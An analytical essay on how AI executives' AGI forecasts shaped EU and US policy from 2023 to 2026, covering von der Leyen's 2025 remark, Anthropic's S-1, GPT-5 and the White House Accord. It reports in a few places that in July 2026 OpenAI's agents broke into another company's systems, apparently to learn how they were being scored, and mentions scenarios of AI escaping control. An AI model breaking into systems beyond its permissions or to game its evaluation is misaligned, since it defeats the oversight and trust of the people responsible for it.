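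Another contract may now include an AGI condition. In February, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report that Amazon would invest $15 billion immediately and $35 billion more if OpenAI either pursued a stock-market listing or reached an AGI milestone. Amazon's later filing confirms the listing condition, and GeekWire reports that the commitment expires at the end of 2028. The public version redacts the definition of the other milestone, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is AGI.

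### What Anthropic told investors

Companies have to be more careful in a prospectus than in an interview. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, falls under the Securities Act of 1933, which lets investors sue over a material false statement or omission without proving that the company meant to deceive.

This makes the filing better evidence of Anthropic's beliefs than a blog post, but it also encourages warnings, because a company can lose a lot of money by leaving out a risk that later materialises and almost none by listing one that never does. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) put the risk section at about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that the section filled 93 of 335 pages, while the risks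 in SpaceX's filing took up 38 of more than 250.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that the risk factors in Anthropic's S-1 filing include the possibility of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thought Anthropic had still played down the danger. He found that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and tried to make Anthropic sound as much like a normal company as possible.

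The risk factors Ortutay quotes describe possibilities, such as models developing too fast for adequate safety measures, and give no dates. Amodei's tone in public is different. Ortutay recalls his warning in September that within a year, and perhaps in only six months, AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents to seize control of the whole internet.

Anthropic came closer to a dated forecast in its amendments. Its safety policy sets a threshold at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of AI progress. On 2 November, the company added that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. It also disclosed that it had previously been slow to notice a large acceleration in its own research (IT之家, *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前*, 2026). Eight days later, Anthropic stated in a second amendment that it had met the threshold. It explained that it based this on "what we expect from future models" and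 its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models (quoted in Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026).

The day before the second amendment, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain about this. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. METR, an outside group, estimated that AI had multiplied the pace of Anthropic's progress by about 1.7, which is also a little short of a doubling.

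None of this is a prediction of AGI, since AI could double the pace of research while remaining worse than people at many other things. It does suggest that Anthropic makes its claims of rapid progress outside interviews too. IT之家 is more sceptical, noting that a prospectus also advertises the company and that a laboratory whose AI is about to speed up its own improvement appeals to investors. The law gives investors limited protection against such promotion. They could sue if Anthropic misreported its measurements, but a sincere expectation about models that don't exist yet is hard to prove false.

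## The European Commission's 2025 statement on human-level AI

On 20 May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission (the EU's executive), told a conference that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year." A civil liberties group later got the Commission to disclose its sources for this prediction, making it one of the few cases in which documents link technologists' claims to an official's words.

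Von der Leyen was arguing for a more flexible budget in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025). The EU plans its spending seven years at a time. It had allocated 90% of the current budget, about €1.2 trillion, from the start, based on plans made in 2019 and 2020. Less than 4%, or under €50 billion, was flexible, in a period that included a pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. She gave AI and natural disasters as examples of things nobody can plan for so far ahead. Right after the sentence about next year, she said it was impossible to know where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget, in 2034.

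Her argument doesn't depend on the forecast being right. If the expected date moved by 24 years within about five years, a budget planner should distrust all such dates, including the new one.

### What the Commission disclosed

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) made a freedom of information request about the statement. Combs (2025) reported in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* that the Commission eventually supplied the sources and quotes behind the statement. According to an open letter quoted in the blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), these were statements by Dario Amodei, Jensen Huang and Sam Altman. The letter describes getting this information as "a lengthy process".

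The disclosure identifies whose forecasts the Commission relied on, which isn't known for most official statements on AI. It doesn't show what effect those forecasts had. A speechwriter could have already wanted an example of unforeseen change and then looked for a striking one.

Combs doesn't reproduce the quotes, but the three men's best-known statements from before the speech only partly support what von der Leyen said. Amodei had named 2026 only as the earliest possible date for powerful AI, and Altman had given no date for AGI. Huang had said at Stanford University in March 2024 that AI might do well on any human test within about five years, or by 2029. The closest match to her claim is on a March 2025 web page, where Anthropic wrote that powerful AI "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027".

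Von der Leyen's sentence was more confident about the date than Amodei's essay was. If the Commission was relying on that essay, it changed "could" to "expect", as his company's website had done two months earlier. But her sentence also predicted less capable AI, because "approach human reasoning" is a far lower standard than outperforming Nobel Prize winners.

### The scientists' letter and the Commission's reply

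The ICCL published the open letter on 10 November 2025. It had 73 signatories from Europe, the UK and North America, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). A week later it had more than 200, according to *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* by Shrishak and Birhane (2025), who both signed the letter. The signatories worked in fields including computer science, cognitive science, psychology, ethics and sociology. Two of them sat on the UN's high-level advisory body on AI, according to a Euractiv report quoted in *Scientists Challenge von der Leyen's AI Timeline Claims in Open Letter*.

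The signatories called the executives' claims "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology" and said that repeating them without independent checks damaged Europe's credibility as a source of scientific knowledge. They also thought the hype was feeding a speculative bubble. CADE Project's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims* reports a more practical argument from the letter, that the Commission both regulates and buys AI, so its staff need to be able to judge what the industry tells them.

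RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* lists the scientists' demands that von der Leyen retract the statement, evaluate marketing claims about AI diligently, and seek impartial scientific evidence. A Commission spokesperson denied to RTÉ that the Commission was forecasting human-level AI for 2026. The spokesperson said its point was only that progress had outpaced earlier forecasts, and that responsible planning meant preparing for different scenarios.

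The spokesperson's reply fits the purpose of the speech, and some of the criticism exaggerated what von der Leyen had said. MLex's summary said she claimed AI would "reach human-level reasoning", and Euractiv wrote of "parity with human intelligence", but she had said only "approach". Her statement that "we expect this to happen already next year" is still a prediction, though, and the spokesperson defended a different, safer claim about how fast AI had progressed so far.

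The executives' financial interest is a good reason to check their forecasts, but it doesn't prove them false. The signatories also called the statement "inaccurate", a claim that required evidence about AI itself. According to CADE Project, they stressed that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning. By then AI had achieved a gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which both experts and superforecasters had thought unlikely. This one result didn't prove that human-level reasoning was near, but it was relevant data.

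### What independent evidence would have said

The Commission could have supported the spokesperson's claim by citing surveys of AI researchers, most of whom didn't run AI companies, without quoting anyone who sells AI. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved 13 years closer.

Von der Leyen compared an old estimate of 2050, which resembles the median estimates in surveys of researchers, with 2026, which Amodei had offered as the earliest possibility. Some of the 24-year difference therefore comes from comparing two kinds of forecast. Comparing the earliest plausible dates from 2020 and 2025, or the medians from both years, would have shown a smaller change.

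Some independent evidence pointed to an early date. Metaculus users, who had no product to sell, had already forecast a weak form of AGI for October 2026. The Commission could have kept "next year" by citing that forecast and explaining how low its threshold was. The first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, would have been an ideal citation for a speech about uncertainty. About a hundred experts wrote it for an international panel that included an EU representative, and it concluded that AI might advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly over the coming months and years.

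The Commission also had its own sources of advice. In April 2024, scientists nominated by academies through its Scientific Advice Mechanism advised commissioners on the use of AI in research, as acatech's *We need A new European institute for AI in science* (2024) describes. The independent panel that the EU's AI Act requires would have been another source, but the Commission was still looking for members in summer 2025, as its *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) shows.

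Von der Leyen had recognised the need for such advice in her 2023 State of the Union address to the European Parliament, where she proposed a global panel on AI modelled on the UN's climate panel, as VOV World reported. In the same address she quoted a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories, listed by the Center for AI Safety, included Altman and Amodei but also two eminent AI scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whereas in 2025 the Commission relied only on the executives.

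### How the sentence looks in December 2026

Von der Leyen's forecast has turned out much better than its critics expected. She predicted only that AI would approach human reasoning. Since the proofs of autumn 2026, AI has surpassed nearly everyone in mathematics, though it trails most people at some other tasks, and this is enough to meet her prediction. Headlines gave the forecast a stronger reading, that AI would match human intelligence by 2026, and that version is very likely to be wrong.

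Better scientific advice might have misled the Commission even more about mathematics. The median researcher in the December 2024 survey expected AI to first solve a major open problem decades later than it did, so Amodei's prediction of "as early as 2026" was much closer.

The Commission's method was still not a good one. If progress had stalled in 2025, the three executives might well have kept making the same forecasts, and the Commission could not have told from those forecasts that progress had stalled. Using several sources with different interests would at least have shown officials how much forecasters disagreed.

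### AGI in the EU's spending plans

Two months after the speech, the Commission proposed a budget of €2 trillion for 2028 to 2034. In her *Statement by President von der Leyen on the next long-term EU budget*, she called it "more strategic, more flexible, more transparent". She had asked for greater flexibility in May, but AI was a small part of her case. Much of the May speech was about emergencies that had already forced the EU to improvise, such as the pandemic, the energy crisis and floods. The Commission would probably have proposed a flexible budget even if Amodei had predicted powerful AI for 2035.

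Shrishak and Birhane make a stronger case about the European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025), which mentions AGI twice. In the section on gigafactories, large computing centres for training AI, the Commission wrote that it expected the next generation of models to "unlock a leap in capabilities, towards Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)", which it described as "matching human capabilities". The second mention is in a passage about helping AI companies grow. The Commission gave no date for AGI and cited no source for its expectation.

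The first passage helps to justify the size of the project. Europe's best AI supercomputers had up to 25,000 advanced processors, and a gigafactory would have more than 100,000. The Commission hoped to mobilise €20 billion for up to five gigafactories, or about €4 billion each. Readers who expect the next models to be only slightly better than the last have less reason to want one.

However, the speech can't have caused the plan, which the Commission published six weeks earlier, on 9 April. Von der Leyen had already announced the €20 billion at a summit in Paris in February, as part of an effort to mobilise €200 billion for AI. The executives' claims were older still, so they could have influenced both the plan and the speech, but so could many other things.

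Officials' reasons were mostly about competition. The Commission described gigafactories as essential for Europe to "compete globally and maintain its strategic autonomy". The Irish Examiner's *EU to build AI gigafactories in €20bn push* described the plan as an attempt to catch up with the United States and China. *AI Continent Action Plan*, an entry in Open Future's EU policy observatory, also describes a shift towards industrial competitiveness. Von der Leyen was still making this argument that September, when she called European AI "crucial for our independence", according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform.

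Even a critic's account supports this explanation. An article in TechBriefly (2025) accused the Commission of having "bought into the hype" about AGI, but also said that its approach of relying on more data centres and data went back to at least 2021. That was before ChatGPT and most of the recent claims about AGI.

The timetable was also normal for industrial policy, but it would have been a strange choice for officials who expected human-level AI within a year. The Commission planned to publish its formal call for gigafactories at the end of 2025, so none of them could have been ready to train models for much of 2026. It also wanted to triple Europe's data-centre capacity over five to seven years.

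Shrishak and Birhane also object to the Commission's Apply AI strategy, which encourages organisations to consider AI when making strategic decisions. They mention the cost of the Commission's own generative AI project, about €7 million over three years, and the nearly €200 million it paid Amazon and Microsoft for cloud services between 2020 and 2024. An official who had never heard of AGI could support all of this because they thought existing AI and cloud services were useful. Shrishak and Birhane's warnings about electricity are serious, since data centres used 22% of Ireland's supply in 2024, but those warnings also apply whatever the reason for building the centres.

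An essay in Tech Policy Press argues that hype works by making decisions seem urgent, and applies this to the Commission's "Omnibus" proposal to change its AI rules. Fear of falling behind the United States and China would create the same urgency.

No public evidence shows that AGI forecasts, rather than this competition, drove the spending. But the two explanations may be hard to separate, because American companies were building enormous data centres partly in the hope of reaching AGI. The executives' forecasts could have influenced Europe indirectly, by encouraging American spending that the EU then tried to match. Early drafts of the plan could help settle this if they showed whether the AGI passage was written before or after the decision to build gigafactories.

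### Citing the executives openly

In her State of the Union address on 16 September 2026, von der Leyen named the source of her argument, so no freedom of information request was needed to identify it. She said that the heads of the most advanced AI companies "have told us that it is time to slow down" on AI that improves itself, and that if the people developing the technology thought so, "we should" too. She promised to bring the major laboratories together to discuss how governments could help them "pace the frontier".

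Stanciuc (2026), in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*, traces that phrase to an essay Amodei had published four days earlier. In it, he asked rival laboratories to slow down, to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and to seek an exemption from American antitrust law so they could coordinate. Altman and Musk backed him the same day. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, publicly disagreed the day before von der Leyen spoke.

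This is better evidence of influence than the 2025 case, because von der Leyen adopted Amodei's wording within days and gave the executives' opinion as her reason. But the executives were calling for a slowdown, not predicting when AGI would arrive, and the break-in by OpenAI's agents that July had given her a separate reason for concern. Her commitments were modest. She gave no date for the meeting and didn't say which companies she would invite, though she promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada and the UK, as Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) reported.

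In the same address, she said that Europe didn't need to develop the most advanced AI to get the greatest value from it. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) calls this a major shift from 2025. The shift doesn't fit well with the theory that belief in near-term AGI drove the EU's plans to build frontier models. AI was far more capable by then, so the theory would predict more enthusiasm for building them. But she may have concluded that Europe was too far behind.

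On 30 November von der Leyen's special envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, presented a report with ten measures running to 2030, along with proposals to reform taxation and the welfare state. According to Gaveas (2026), in *Στη φον ντερ Λάιεν η έκθεση για τον μετασχηματισμό οικονομίας και κοινωνίας*, the report describes the next 12 to 18 months as critical. The flexible budget that von der Leyen argued for in 2025 would not begin until January 2028, when most of that time will have passed.

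## How officials in Washington used short timelines, 2023 to 2026

American officials have heard the AI companies' forecasts for longer than von der Leyen has, often in person. Between 2023 and 2026 they adopted the idea that AGI was near, rejected it, and then partly returned to it. AI also changed a lot in those years, so the order of events is important evidence about what they were reacting to.

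### The Senate hearings of 2023

On 16 May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a hearing on AI by playing a fake recording of himself. ChatGPT had written the words, and software trained on his speeches had imitated his voice (official transcript: Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024). In their opening remarks, the senators spoke mostly about what AI could already do and about lost jobs. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said they couldn't have held the hearing a year earlier because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". He wondered whether AI would turn out to be more like the printing press or the atom bomb. Sam Altman, the best-known witness, told the senators he wasn't sure how long AGI would take.

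Forecasts played a larger part in the second hearing, on 25 July (*Oversight of A.I* transcript, 2024). Amodei testified that there was a "substantial risk" that AI would be able to supply every missing step in making a biological weapon within two to three years. Yoshua Bengio said that he and many other leading researchers now thought human-level AI could arrive "within a few years or decades", and that its arrival in five years would be "really worrisome". Stuart Russell added that many researchers saw AGI on the horizon, though he didn't think language models were AGI.

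Blumenthal drew on the written testimony in his opening statement. "The urgency here demands action," he said, then reminded the witnesses that several of them had "put the timeline at 2 years" for the most severe biological dangers. This is one of the clearest cases of an American lawmaker citing technologists' timelines as a reason to legislate. But those timelines were for AI that could help someone make a weapon, and such AI might exist long before AGI. Amodei's spoken testimony also gave a slightly longer period and described the danger as a risk, not a certainty.

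The witnesses seem to have influenced what Blumenthal wanted as well as how soon he wanted it. In May, his opening statement proposed testing, disclosure of known risks, legal liability and bans on some uses. By July he also wanted a new regulatory agency and a licensing scheme, which Altman had proposed at the May hearing. But Blumenthal gave other reasons for hurrying, including the 2024 election, Congress's failure to regulate social media in time, and constituents who kept telling him that AI was "scary".

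Congress did not create the agency. Hawley had predicted this in July, when he complained that there was a lot of talk about large technology companies and "absolutely zero movement" on serious legislation.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that this was the first of 32 recommendations and that the commission wanted the Pentagon to make the project a national priority. The commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". The Washington Times (2024) described the aim as AI that surpasses anything China has created.

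Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, explained the reasoning to Axios (2025) the following February. He said AGI seemed to be "the direction that everyone is headed" and that it was critical for the United States to get there first. The government would do this through contracts with AI companies, though the commission had left the details to the executive branch. He compared the project to the space race.

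This argument assumes that AGI is achievable and that China wants it, but it doesn't depend on when AGI will arrive. An official who expected AGI in 2045 could still want a head start. A nearer date mainly makes the head start more urgent and its cost easier to justify. The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a journalist critical of the AI race, called the evidence behind the recommendation "threadbare".

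Donald Trump's allies had thought of the Manhattan Project before the commission did. According to Semafor's *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?*, they prepared for "AI Manhattan Projects" during the 2024 campaign, although Trump himself didn't campaign on AI.

### Buchanan, Vance and a plan without AGI

In March 2025, Ben Buchanan, President Biden's former special adviser on AI, gave the forecasts their strongest endorsement from anyone with White House experience. He was speaking to Ezra Klein in an interview that The New York Times titled "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming". According to Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, Buchanan thought transformative AI was likely before the end of the decade and policymakers needed to take that possibility more seriously. Marcus, in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, agreed that AGI would matter enormously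 but thought Klein was far too certain that it was near. The interview's title was also misleading, because the officials it referred to had just lost their jobs.

Buchanan's account of his own work is more useful evidence because it covers a major policy. In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China. In late 2025, Buchanan said in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that these controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies". Officials had justified them by saying that China could use the chips to design nuclear weapons and break codes.

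Buchanan's own conviction came largely from a 2020 paper that Amodei co-wrote on scaling laws, which describe how AI models improve predictably as developers use more computing power. So a technologist probably did influence American chip policy, but through a measured trend that other researchers could check. Buchanan was speaking with hindsight and had reason to present his decisions as sound, but the dates support him. The controls came out nearly two months before ChatGPT and well before most of the recent AGI forecasts.

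The Trump administration began by lifting restrictions on American AI companies. Trump revoked Biden's order on safety testing on his first day back in office. On 11 February 2025, at a summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance said that the world faced "a new industrial revolution, one on par with the invention of the steam engine" (Fortune, 2025). He drew the opposite conclusion from Blumenthal, saying that the "AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" and that the revolution would never happen if regulators deterred innovators from taking risks.

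Vance then read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and lose control of the result. Axios' *First look* (2026) states as fact that he read it, and Vance had said so himself in a May 2025 interview. When the interviewer asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. He said the forecast worried him, but no public evidence shows that it changed his policy that year.

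In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which Anthropic had tried to influence with its forecast of powerful AI by January 2029. The plan didn't mention AGI, which the US-China commission had made its top priority eight months earlier. *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), an article from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, welcomed the omission on the grounds that the term was arbitrary and had no clear definition.

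### The launch of GPT-5

Altman spent much of 2025 raising expectations for GPT-5. He had long disparaged its predecessor, GPT-4, as the "dumbest model any of you will ever have to use again", according to Windows Central, and shortly before the launch he compared GPT-5's development to the Manhattan Project. Fortune (2025) reported that he told journalists the day before the launch that using the model felt like talking to "a PhD-level expert in any topic". He called it a "significant step" towards AGI, without saying that it was AGI. But in January he had written that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, and many people connected the two statements.

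News organisations also treated the launch as a test. Hürriyet Daily News, in the headline of *GPT-5 arrives*, called the model a barometer for whether the hype about AI was justified. At the launch on 7 August, Altman talked mostly about how useful the model would be to ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users.

Many of those users were unhappy. OpenAI had built GPT-5 to send each question automatically to one of several underlying models, but this routing malfunctioned. The company had also set tight usage limits. People who liked the warmer manner of an older model, GPT-4o, complained until OpenAI brought it back. Altman admitted that the company had "totally screwed up" parts of the launch (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch*). A complaint more relevant to when AGI will arrive was that GPT-5 seemed only a little better than the models just before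 it.

On Saturday 9 August David Sacks, the investor who was then Trump's adviser on AI, posted an essay of about 600 words on X. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* and Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, covered it as a statement of where the White House stood. "The Doomer narratives were wrong," Sacks wrote. According to those narratives, he explained, the leading model would use its intelligence to improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. He gave several reasons for thinking that the opposite was happening:

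- The leading models scored about the same on benchmarks.
- Companies kept overtaking each other, which shouldn't be possible once one of them had taken off.
- Models were developing different strengths, such as coding or mathematics.
- Models were "still at zero in terms of setting their own objective function", so they needed people to direct them and check their work.

He concluded that predictions of mass unemployment were "as overhyped as AGI itself".

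Sacks was more careful in the rest of the post than in its opening line. The full text, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct*, doesn't mention GPT-5 by name and relies on releases from several companies. Sacks praised the companies' progress and wrote that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change". Tyler Cowen, who runs the blog, liked GPT-5 but agreed with Sacks that it counted against the more extreme scenarios.

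Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI policy, wrote on X that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Marcus reported in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Krishnan was annoyed again when *AI 2027*'s lead author later postponed his predicted dates.

### What one launch could prove

Sacks was right that no company had taken off, but the forecasters he was criticising hadn't expected a take-off by August 2025. In *AI 2027*, AI agents are still unreliable in mid-2025, and runaway improvement comes two years later. Both Sacks and his opponents would have predicted close competition in 2025, so it couldn't show which of them was right.

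Whether Krishnan was right depends on what he meant by "imminent". If he meant within a few months, GPT-5 was good evidence, because it showed roughly what OpenAI was ready to sell. If he meant within about five years, it was weak evidence. Suppose an official in July 2025 gave AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2030. Suppose also that a disappointing launch was 40% likely if AGI was going to arrive by then and 60% likely if it wasn't. After the launch, the official's estimate should have been:

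(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.12 / 0.54 ≈ 22%

That is a real change, but far from proof. To lower the estimate from 30% to 1%, a disappointing launch would have to be about 42 times as likely if AGI were further off as if it were near.

The launch may not have justified even the smaller change, because GPT-5 fell exactly on METR's trend line for the length of task AI can complete, as Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* pointed out. The disappointment came partly from the name, because people expected each new GPT number to mean a much bigger model, and GPT-5 wasn't one. OpenAI had also released several improved models since GPT-4, including o3, so users compared GPT-5 with those and saw a small step. If the company had called o3 "GPT-5", it might have avoided the bad headlines.

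The trend had its own problems. In the same week, METR reported that AI agents often wrote working code that nobody could use as it was, because of poor testing, formatting or general quality. So although fitting the trend meant that progress hadn't slowed in the way many people thought, it didn't prove that AGI was near.

A writer for Transformer feared that GPT-5's launch would make officials complacent. That effect is hard to show, because the White House had settled its position before the launch. It revoked Biden's testing rules in January, dropped "safety" from the name of the government's AI Safety Institute in June, and left AGI out of the Action Plan in July. Sacks and Krishnan already held this position, and they could now use GPT-5 as a new argument for it.

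The GPT-5 launch may have had more effect on how the industry talked. Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*, described executives abandoning the term "AGI" that month. Altman now called it "not a super-useful term". Eric Schmidt, who in April had predicted AGI within three to five years, was urging Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI. But Altman had already called AGI "a very sloppy term" in January, well before GPT-5 came out.

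Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, thought that Altman was trying to avoid regulation and that it was smarter for companies to discuss AGI privately with their investors. Critics had previously accused the same executives of predicting AGI to attract money. Both accusations could be true of one company at different times, but critics who find a selfish motive in every statement can't use motive to tell which statements are false.

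Some of Sacks's reasons have held up better than others. Several American companies still compete closely at the frontier, as he hoped. His claim that models don't set their own goals looks much weaker since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, apparently to learn how the researchers were scoring them. METR's estimate that AI had sped up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7 is also some evidence of the self-improvement he had dismissed, though the other companies haven't fallen far behind.

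### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company gave it only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software. It easily found flaws in OpenBSD and the Linux kernel, both known for their security, according to TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs*. After a White House briefing on the model, Vance held a call with Musk, Altman, Amodei and the heads of Google and Microsoft, and told them that "we all need to work together on this". On 17 April Fortune (2026) carried an Associated Press report that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was about to meet Amodei to discuss the model.

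By early May, officials were considering a formal government review of new models before release, much like the Biden policy that Trump had revoked. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes how far the administration had moved:

- It opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to Mythos from about 50 companies to 120.
- The National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft's products.
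- Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models. The former AI Safety Institute would test them.

When Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025, he promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

Platformer's columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, attributes the change to Mythos. The model's abilities seem to have been real. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found that it was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. But Sacks had also recently left his post as White House AI adviser, and voters were turning against data centres. Leo Schwartz, writing for The Information, blames staff turnover, turf battles and clashing views for disrupting the plan to avoid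 regulation.

Officials also disagreed with each other. According to *Vance warns AI shouldn't outrank humans in war*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to monitor powerful models more closely, while Sacks was still campaigning for lighter oversight. Officials drafted an executive order in response to models like Mythos, but Trump decided at the last minute not to sign it, even though the scheme was voluntary. Some officials were phasing out Anthropic's models because of the company's dispute with the Pentagon, while others were helping agencies get access to them.

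### From "hoax" to accord

The break-in by OpenAI's agents in July did not obviously change Trump's mind. On 12 September, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. Two days later, Trump dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity as a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (September 2026). In Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026), Vance expressed unease about the technology but still opposed "excessive regulation".

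On 29 September, fifteen days after the "hoax" remark, Trump and the heads of AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, but the signatories called it "morally binding" and left open the possibility of making it law later (Webindia123, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*, 2026). The companies also agreed to protect against AI gaining access to systems it shouldn't (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). That commitment fits the July break-in much better than any forecast of AGI.

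Negotiating with six companies presumably took longer than fifteen days, so the White House was probably already working on the accord when Trump called the danger a hoax. His remark is therefore a poor guide to what his officials were doing. He also backed a rapid expansion of data centres on the day of the signing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

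The accord's name is not evidence that the government expects superintelligence. An executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to call all AI "super intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), so the official term now covers even simple chatbots.

On 4 October Trump announced a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, October 2026). The task force soon set deadlines for the voluntary promises. On 3 December the White House said that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026).

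In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further than the accord by introducing the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. The bill's supporters depend on short timelines more than the accord's signatories do, because a ban makes little sense to someone who thinks superintelligence is fifty years away.

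### Claims, demonstrations and incidents compared

| Period | Claims about the future | What AI did | What officials said and did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2022 | Musk had said AGI was likely by 2029 | ChatGPT released (November) | Chip export controls (October) |
| March–July 2023 | Amodei: AI might enable biological attacks in 2–3 years; Bengio: human-level AI possible in about five | GPT-4 released | Two Senate hearings; Blumenthal calls for an agency; seven companies make voluntary commitments |
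| September–November 2024 | Altman: superintelligence possible in "a few thousand days"; Amodei: powerful AI "as early as 2026" | OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1 | Commission proposes a Manhattan Project for AGI |
| January–March 2025 | Altman: "we know how to build AGI"; Anthropic: powerful AI by January 2029 | China's DeepSeek R1 | Trump revokes testing rules; Vance attacks "hand-wringing about safety" |
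| April–July 2025 | *AI 2027* | Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad | Vance says he has read *AI 2027*; Action Plan omits AGI |
| August 2025 | Altman: GPT-5 a "significant step" towards AGI | GPT-5 disappoints many users | Sacks and Krishnan reject imminent AGI |
| January–May 2026 | Amodei: powerful AI perhaps 1–2 years away | Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Vance calls AI company heads; officials plan reviews; Trump leaves an order unsigned |
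| July–September 2026 | Musk: AI able to do "anything digital" by the end of 2027; Amodei calls for a slowdown | Incident: OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face (July) | Trump says "hoax"; Sanders and Casar propose a ban; White House Accord |
| October–December 2026 | Altman and others propose limits on how far AI may exceed people | Proofs of famous mathematical conjectures | Task force set up; deadlines for auditors |

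Official concern rose sharply in spring 2023 and again in spring 2026, each time just after officials saw a new AI model do something they hadn't seen before. Confident forecasts were at least as common in early 2025, but the administration was removing safety rules then, which suggests that forecasts alone were not enough to alarm officials.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the administration that took office in January 2025 had promised deregulation and might have ignored any warning. Vance is a better test because he held the same job throughout. He read *AI 2027* in 2025 and continued to oppose regulation. In 2026, a briefing on Mythos led him to speak by phone with the heads of five companies.

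The forecasts could still have helped, because someone who had already read about AI that escapes control may have understood the briefing faster or taken it more seriously. Anthropic also made claims about Mythos when it told the public why it had decided to restrict the model, and a company benefits when people believe its product is extraordinarily powerful. But the government didn't have to take Anthropic's word for it, because the National Security Agency could try the model itself, while the government had no such way to check a prediction about 2027.

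The evidence on incidents is much weaker, because there was only one large incident, the July break-in, and other events soon followed it. By the time of the accord, more than two months later, Amodei had called for a slowdown with Altman's and Musk's support, and the midterm elections were close. Any of these could have led the White House to negotiate, as could the work that officials had already begun after Mythos.

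### One forecast, opposite policies

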